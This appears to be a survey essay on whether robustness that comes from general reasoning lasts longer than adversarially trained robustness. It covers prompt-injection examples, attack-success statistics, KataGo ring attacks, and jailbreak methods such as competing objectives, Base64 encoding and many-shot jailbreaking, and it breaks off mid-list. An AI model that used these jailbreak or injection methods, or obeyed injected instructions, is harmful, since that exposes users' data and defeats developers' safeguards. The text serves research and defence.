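# Is robustness from general reasoning more durable than robustness that is trained in?

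## What the question asks and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Much of the research in the 2010s was on image classifiers, which label pictures. More recent work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Attacks on language models are mostly jailbreaks or prompt injections.

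In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who looks for an input that gets the model to break its developer's rules. A common method is to wrap the request in a story. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic describes a request for a scene in a novel that includes a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model went along with the scene but withheld the script of the call, on the grounds that it would work just as well in a real call.

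In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who regularly asks Google's Gemini model to summarise unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends an email containing an instruction to forward the user's private messages. Instructions and data both reach the model as text, and current models do not separate them perfectly, so the model may follow an instruction that it should only have summarised. Training against harmful content does little here, because forwarding an email is a legitimate action.

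A model can resist such attacks for two reasons. Trained-in robustness comes from training that targets attacks or refusal. In adversarial training, for instance, the developer generates attacks, ideally against the model being trained, and rewards the model for resisting them. Robustness from reasoning comes from general competence, chiefly from thinking a case through before answering. Reasoning models do this in a chain of thought, which is text they write before the answer. A capable model may work out that an email has no authority to give it orders even if its training included no such emails.

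Mythos 5.1 may have refused the phone script because its training included many fictional framings, or because it worked out at the time what a reader could do with the script. Its explanation is only weak evidence of reasoning, since training on well-explained refusals would also produce explanations.

Robustness from general reasoning may last longer than trained-in robustness because it should not depend on a list of attacks. Adversarial training improves resistance to known attacks, as Shi and colleagues note, but nobody can list all the possible ones. A model that understands its rules and its situation should not need a list. However, Shi and colleagues also found that Gemini models with better instruction-following were in some cases easier to attack, since injected instructions are also instructions. General competence can help both attackers and defenders, and only experiments can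 show which it helps more.

### Four senses of "durable"

A defence is durable if it still works after circumstances change. Four kinds of change matter, and a defence can withstand one but fail under another.

Attackers may invent a new kind of attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained to find prompt injections. An early version found a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The rate was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on the attacker's output. That is a large gain against a class of attack OpenAI already knew about, but there was almost no gain on a benchmark of injections written by human competitors. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

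An attacker may also adapt by studying the particular defence and revising the attack until it works. The revised attack need not be a new kind of attack. For example, if a model has learned to distrust emails marked "urgent", the attacker can leave that word out.

Attackers also grow stronger while developers replace their models, so a result about one attacker and one model goes out of date. In an example from Anthropic, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, to place prompt injections in 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model write a long chain of thought, Shade succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios. A newer Shade with longer and more varied training succeeded in 36 of the same scenarios against the same model.

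Further training is the remaining threat. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published, and train it further (fine-tuning), which can weaken or remove ordinary refusal training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed protections meant to survive fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) recounts that small changes to the attack, such as another random seed or prompt template, overturned conclusions from the original evaluation of those protections. It also argues that a defence that holds for a fixed number of training steps has not shown much, because the attacker chooses how long to train after the model is released. The person fine-tuning the model need not intend harm, since *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that unusual but harmless training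 examples can also undermine safety training. A model may therefore refuse every jailbreak in a test suite and still lose its refusals when a customer fine-tunes it for an ordinary task.

### Counting successful attacks

Robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, this generally refers to the share of goals the attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the goals are to get answers to 50 harmful requests, for example, it is the share of those requests that the attacker got answered. The rate depends on how many attempts the attacker had. The attack success rate at k attempts is the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

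Suppose that every attempt on a target succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 2%, an attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, just over 50% in 35, and about 87% (1 − 0.98^100) in 100. Cutting p tenfold, to 0.2%, lowers the chance for 100 attempts to 18%, but it rises back to 86% with 1,000 attempts. Attackers can use a script to send attempts in bulk, so few would stop after one attempt, which is all the single-attempt figure measures.

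Experiments show the same thing. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small, old open-weight model, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none counted as a success. With 100 answers per request, an AI judge found at least one success for half of the requests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested AI agents with attacks from a public competition. After 10 to 100 attempts per behaviour, most agents had broken their rules on nearly all the behaviours tested.

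Comparisons between studies go wrong for the same reason. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single try. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

The formula holds for a single target but misleads when applied to an average rate across targets. Suppose 100 requests have an average single-attempt success rate of 2%. If the rate is 2% for every request, 100 attempts at each will break about 87 of them. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the same number of attempts will break two. Real targets lie somewhere between. The older Shade succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts on Sonnet 5 with extended thinking. If all 40 scenarios had been equally hard, 200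 attempts at each would have broken about 18, but Shade broke 7.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this unevenness to forecast attack success. It models the spread of p across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, and derives that when the number of attempts N is large, the share of unbroken requests shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A low α means that many requests are very hard to break. With α = 0.5, for example, halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. The paper also shows that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against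 GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another at a single attempt but better at 15. Single-attempt success rates can therefore be misleading about which attack is more effective, as well as about the size of the risk.

Measured robustness also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when an AI judge looked for specific and convincing answers. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. The rule for combining attempts matters too. The ordinary rule counts a request as broken if any of k attempts succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if all k succeed, so its rate falls as k grows. Its rule is suited to measuring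 how reliable an attack is, but a defender who must prevent every leak needs the ordinary one.

### Static tests, adaptive tests and access

A static test replays a fixed set of attacks. It takes little effort to run and anyone can repeat it, but it covers only known attacks, and developers can train on similar ones. An adaptive test lets the attacker revise attacks in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that only adaptive tests can support a claim of robustness, after fully or largely breaking all 12 published defences they examined.

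The two kinds of test also give different results on recent models. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised the wording in a fixed way almost always failed, but a search that branched out from its more promising attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests.

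Many tests are only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to the model under test. When a static benchmark is built from attack competitions, the models targeted in those competitions tend to score worse on it because people wrote some of the attacks for them. Anthropic leaves such models out of its comparisons.

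Results also depend on what the attacker can see. An attacker with full access to a model's internals can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the output, and use that to guide the search. An attacker who can only query the model reads each answer and tries again. Nasr and colleagues add a middle case, in which the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. Open-weight models give everyone full access. A model that a company runs on its own servers usually allows only queries, though an attacker can still develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one, a method called transfer.

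Tests often favor the attacker in other ways too. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which participants could see the whole conversation their injection would enter. Real attackers rarely can, and they may get caught if they try repeatedly. The attack success rates are better read as stress-test results than as forecasts of how often real attacks will succeed.

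### Telling the two sources apart

Frontier models, the most capable of their day, have both kinds of robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasoning model that also went through adversarial training. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits "new robustness safety training techniques" but does not describe them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also the more capable model, so it is unclear from this result how much of the gain came from robustness training. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

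Public trials have the same problem. The programmer Willison (2026) discusses a challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to make an email assistant leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed, and Willison credits the training that AI companies now do against prompt injections. That may well be right, but the capability of the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the owner's written rules against obeying emails could also have contributed. As Willison says, the result doesn't settle much about how the assistant would do against better attackers. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, zero successes in 6,000 would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05% per attempt.

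Three kinds of comparison are more informative. One varies how much a single model reasons, with its training fixed. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this using attacks with harmless goals, such as getting a model to answer 42 to a sum, and reported that attacks often, though not always, succeeded less as the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI had not trained the models against those attacks. However, a model may use its chain of thought to recall rules it learned in training, in which case extra reasoning makes trained-in robustness more effective rather than replacing it. Results also depend on the attacker. The older version of Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.3% of attempts with thinking and 0.15% without, while the newer version succeeded in 19.47% with thinking and 40.30% without. The thinking setting also needs checking, since Gray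 Swan had earlier labelled some runs "without thinking" when thinking was on, an error that Anthropic has since corrected.

Another approach is to compare models of similar ability but different training. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 13 leading models faced 272,000 attack attempts, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General capability was only weakly related to robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of only three models run with thinking switched on, so thinking alone did not make it robust. Differences in training are the most likely explanation for the spread, but this is an inference because the training methods are undisclosed.

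The last comparison holds the training method fixed and varies ability by using models of several sizes. The GPT-5.6 family offers a rough version of this. On the benchmark of human-written injections, Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable member, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. That looks like a benefit of capability if OpenAI trained all three alike. Researchers can avoid this assumption by giving every size of an open-weight family the same training.

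## Image classifiers and Go programs, 2013 to 2024

Since 2013, researchers have known that an image classifier can label a photo correctly but mislabel a copy that people can't tell from the original. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. An attacker with full access to the classifier can make one by slightly brightening or darkening each pixel, whichever pushes the classifier towards a mistake.

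High accuracy on ordinary photos gives little protection against adversarial changes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that a classifier without adversarial training labelled 77.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.4%, 24.6%, 10.2% and then 1.0% as the researchers allowed larger changes.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into object classes, and made models resistant to attacks that alter an image in a single step. Some models even did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack used the correct label to calculate the change, and the models had learned to read the label from the resulting pattern, which was a quirk of that attack.

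Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a more general goal. The developer first chooses a set S of allowed changes to an image, then looks for the model that does best when the attacker always picks the worst change in S:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change and θ the model's parameters. The loss L is high when the model does badly on the image, and E is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the change that maximizes the loss, and the developer solves the outer one by finding parameters that keep this worst-case loss small.

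Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and S let each value change by up to 8. In each training step, the program takes a batch of labelled photos and shifts each pixel value by a random amount within that limit. It then calculates which direction of change in each value would raise the loss, moves the value by 2 in that direction, and does this seven times. If a move takes a value past the limit, the program sets it back to the limit, so a value that began at 100 stays between 92 and 108. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photos, keeping the correct labels. For the next batch, it calculates new alterations using the adjusted model.

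The formula is incomplete until someone specifies S, the set of allowed changes. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack that stays within S can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks. But it doesn't cover changes outside S, and in practice it isn't proven even within S, because seven steps only approximate the worst change.

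The resulting CIFAR-10 model labelled 87.3% of clean photos correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%. Adversarial training also required some general capacity in the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the strong attack, the networks gave the same answer for every image.

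### Which defences survived

Researchers proposed many other defences, and most did not last. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on disrupting the usual method of finding harmful changes, so that it searched in the wrong direction, but the harmful changes still existed.

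Some defences passed each image through a clean-up filter that prevented the attacker from calculating which way to change the pixels. Since the filter barely alters the image, the attacker could run it as normal but leave it out of that calculation. Where a defence altered images at random, the attacker could average the calculation over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to break six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Four of them, tested on their own, fell to 0% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what they had reported.

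Earlier defences had often faced only static attacks, but by 2020 nearly all new ones came with adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen of the new defences they examined, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. The original tests had often reused an attack adapted to some earlier defence. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks case by case. Several defences also combined a new idea with adversarial training but were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. The 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in defences for language models.

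Adversarial training was therefore the defence that lasted, as long as attackers kept to the set of changes chosen for training. Against other changes, the results were mixed. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once changes grew slightly larger than those in training, although it kept considerable resistance to changes measured in another way. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on photos overlaid with faint geometric patterns. This made the networks more resistant to patterns of other shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. A person who had learned to ignore a pattern of blue triangles would hardly need new training to ignore a red one.

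### What scale added

In the 2020s, researchers tried adversarial training with far more data and computing power. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce the computation needed, their AdvXL method used small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then switched briefly to full-size images and stronger attacks at the end. On ImageNet, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 4 out of 255, the largest model labelled 71.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with the previous best of 59.6%.

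AdvXL also improved robustness to kinds of change not used in its training. That training limited how far any single pixel could move, but an attacker might instead have a budget for the whole image and spend it on large changes to a few pixels. An earlier model, also trained with the per-pixel limit, scored 57.7% under that limit, 47.0% when the limit applied to the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), and 22.2% when it applied to the sum of the absolute changes. The largest AdvXL model scored 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7% on the same tests. The three limits are not equivalent, so a lower score may partly reflect a harsher test, but the gain over the earlier model is large on all three. Broader training data seems to have made trained-in robustness less narrow.

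Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far scale could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images each and fitted curves of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but E remains. Guided by these curves, they trained a model that reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. The curves also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%. Even with unlimited good data, getting there would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

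Part of the remaining error came from S. The limit of 8 per pixel was meant to allow only changes that don't matter to a person, but it also allows some that do. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model, and the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In some, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Assuming people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full test would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the model scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%, so most of the gap between them was not due to invalid images.

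The record has hardly changed since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and the best scored 75.28% on this CIFAR-10 test. Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, by an average of 7.6 points on this test and 8.5 on ImageNet compared with a normally trained network of the same or a similar design.

Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to how robust an adversarially trained model will be. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two ImageNet models that label 75.3% and 75.0% of clean images correctly. Under AutoAttack, the first scores 38.8% and the second 53.6%.

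### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers may have been fragile because they were not yet good enough at their task. Go provides a way to check this, because the open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had always trained against an opponent that was trying to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its parameters. The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, by getting it to pass too early and lose on points. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

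The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The attacker drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. The unmodified attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained against.

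KataGo's look-ahead search is the closest equivalent in this period to thinking for longer. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of games to the ring attack. In tests of 50 games each, it lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million. More search helped, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The search also relies on KataGo's neural network to judge the positions it reaches, which probably limits how much it can correct the network's mistakes.

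In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used little search. After further training against that version, the attacker won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the one built by KataGo's developers, which by then included more than twice as much training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general play. For the third, the researchers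 trained a new Go program based on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network that KataGo and similar programs use. They then trained new attackers against all three.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
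| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
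| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are only comparable where the defender used the same amount of search, but no defence held against every new attacker. In the gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board kept it from taking one back. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule forbids. The other attacks were all variations on the ring attack, differing in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find all of these variations about equally easy to deal with.

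Training against attacks did increase the computing power they required. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and the separately trained attacker almost never won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Yet the attacker from the last round, trained with only 26% as much computing power as its opponent, still won 42% of games when that opponent searched far more positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. The bottleneck was finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defensive half of the nine rounds. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Researchers soon applied adversarial training to language models too, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes its use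 on models of many sizes.

The vision transformer's losses rule out the simplest explanation, that the usual type of network cannot represent rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. KataGo was very strong in the kinds of games that good players play, but a program that plays only an equally strong copy of itself may see few of the positions a strange, weak opponent would create.

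### Broad training and natural changes

General training worked better against changes that nobody had designed to cause errors. CLIP, presented by OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from a very large collection of images and their captions. It can sort photos into classes it was never specifically trained to recognise by checking which description fits best. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose accuracy when the same objects appear in sketches, artistic renderings and other unfamiliar kinds of picture. CLIP reduced this loss by up to 75%. If an ordinary classifier fell from 80% to 60%, a 75% reduction would mean a fall of 5 points instead of 20.

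Part of any such gain could come from the model being better overall, since classifiers that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on the new pictures. The CLIP paper therefore measured effective robustness, the accuracy on new pictures beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that OpenAI's CLIP models score well above the usual trend across five collections of such pictures.

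CLIP's robustness may come from the variety of its training images rather than from their captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared models trained on the same images with and without captions. On most of the tests, both kinds followed the same robustness trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that the captions do matter. Under either explanation, the robustness came from broad training without attacks.

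But an attack tests a model differently from a natural change in the images. When a model is tested on a new collection of pictures, its score is still an average over them. An attacker looks for the worst case near each image, which is the "max" in the formula above. A model that correctly labels 99.9% of the possible variations on each photo will do very well on the first kind of test, but it can fail the second on every photo if the attacker can find the remaining 0.1%.

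Zimmerli and colleagues applied the same kinds of alteration to 36 image models without searching for each model's weak points, so their study mostly measures natural robustness. Attack success rates were about 3 points lower for models with ten times more training data and about 13 points lower for models with ten times more parameters, though larger models also tended to have more data. Six people took a simpler version of the test, with ten classes and one kind of pattern, and stayed above 93% accuracy even when the pattern covered much of the image.

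Researchers still had to train CLIP specifically to resist attackers. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) adversarially trained it on a web-scale collection of images, using the same kind of attack as Mądry and colleagues. But in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024), a version of CLIP adversarially trained on images was on average no more robust than the original when the attacker altered the text instead.

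By 2024, adversarial training had withstood years of new attack methods within the limits its developers had chosen, but had often failed against changes outside them. General ability had helped with unfamiliar pictures and made robustness easier to train in, but superhuman skill at Go had not stopped a weak player from winning with one trick. None of these systems could reason in words about what an opponent was doing. A Go teacher can explain the ring trap to a beginner in a few sentences, and the beginner can then avoid versions of it that neither has seen. KataGo could neither take in such an explanation nor work one out, so its defeats do not show how a system that could do both would fare.

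## Growing capability and safety training in language models, 2022 to 2025

A developer can explain to a language model what requests to refuse and why, which was impossible with KataGo. A capable model will follow the explanation, but it will also follow more of what an attacker writes. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022. Over the next three years, studies produced conflicting results on whether more capable models are harder or easier to jailbreak.

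### Safety training that lags behind ability

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in *Jailbroken* (2023) that greater ability brings new weaknesses. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, gives a chatbot most of its abilities. Instruction training then teaches it to do what users ask, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of those requests.

An attacker can set the goals of these stages against each other, a weakness that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. For example, the attacker can ask the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and in the text it learned from, a refusal very rarely follows such an opening. This worked for 22% of harmful requests on GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, compared with 6% when the researchers asked for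 a plain greeting instead.

The conflict lies in the training objective. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose method the company built on for GPT-4, learned to maximise a sum of roughly this form:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, and r is a score for how much people would approve of the answer, including its safety. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. The KL term measures how much π differs from π₀, and the last term rewards π for still predicting ordinary text z well. The constants β and γ weight these two terms. Safety enters only through r, so training trades it off against staying close to the earlier model. A larger model trained with the same objective faces the same trade-off.

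The second weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training did not address. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard code that turns any data into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the code in pretraining, but OpenAI had probably not trained it to refuse encoded requests.

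They tried 30 prompts of these and other kinds on 32 harmful requests from the companies' safety tests. The table shows the share of requests that the models answered.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request in Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Several techniques combined | Did not work | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

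GPT-4 resisted the role play better than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo but did worse against the encoded requests, which GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not read. Greater ability had removed some weaknesses and added others, and Wei and colleagues expected this to continue. They noted that GPT-4 could not yet reliably read another simple cipher but that its successor might.

Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The popular role-play prompt never worked on it, and it refused even a harmless request inside the same role play. Yet for every request on the list, at least one other attack worked. The best three of the 28 attacks were also tested on 317 further requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

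Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they call safety-capability parity. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers may also struggle to recognize the request. This is a reason not to rely on scale alone, but it also supports the case for robustness from reasoning. If attacks succeed because safety training covers only part of what a model can do, a model that used all its abilities to decide whether to answer would not have that gap.

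The gap has narrowed since the models of early 2023. Attacks that disguise a request's wording in a fixed way almost always failed in the 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. This could be because developers trained on disguised requests, or because the models now recognise a request once they have decoded it. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence of mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques, on the theory that a model may resist each technique alone but not all of them together.

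### Learning from the attacker's examples

The ability to read longer inputs soon made a new attack possible. At the start of 2023, a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a long essay. Within about a year, some could take in the length of several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled the input with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added the question they wanted answered. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five dialogues but worked consistently with 256.

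The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. This is very useful. For instance, a user can show a model a few product descriptions in the house style, and it will write the next one to match. In a many-shot attack, the examples show an assistant that never refuses.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of the examples follows a power law:

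−E[log P] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, and E is an average over questions. The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely. C sets the starting point, and α sets how quickly the examples take effect. The curve cannot fall below K, however many examples are added.

For a single question with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−8), or about 0.03%, with one example. It rises to 14% with 16 examples and 61% with 256.

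In-context learning on harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve. On many tasks, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so an attacker needed fewer examples to jailbreak them. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), suggests that larger models were more exposed because they tend to be better at learning from context. If so, their general competence directly helped the attacker.

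Training against the attack increased the number of examples it needed but did not prevent it. Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten examples, then tested them with up to about 30. The training raised C but left α almost unchanged. If it had doubled C from 8 to 16 in the calculation above, the attacker would have needed 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%. That fourfold increase may be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but prompt length limits were growing by much more than that. A lasting defence would have to raise K or bring α close to zero, so that adding examples stops helping the attacker.

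The attacker's examples did not have to match the topic of the real question. When that question was about deception, examples about discrimination alone did not work, but a varied set that left out deception worked as well as examples about deception. The model seems to have generalised from many kinds of harmful answer to harmful answers in general.

A much simpler defence, a plain-language warning before and after the prompt, did better than training. It cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. The warning did not change the model, so it must have worked through the model's general ability to understand and follow instructions. However, this was the standard attack, and an attacker who knew about the warning could have looked for a way round it.

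Later work has confirmed the effect but complicated the explanation. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that context length is the main factor, more than the properties of the attack. If so, the weakness may be partly a difficulty with long prompts in general. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes another prompt-based defence, which adds one fixed example of safe behaviour and needs no training.

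The finding that larger models were easier to jailbreak in this way comes from the Claude 2.0 generation, which did not have extended thinking, so it does not establish a general rule about capable models. Anthropic had added some protections to its systems before it published the attack in April 2024.

### Size and adversarial training under controlled conditions

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* gave open-weight models of different sizes the same training, to separate the effect of size from that of training. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were pretrained on much more data.

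The researchers turned the models into classifiers by replacing the final layer with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. There were six such tasks:

- whether an email is spam
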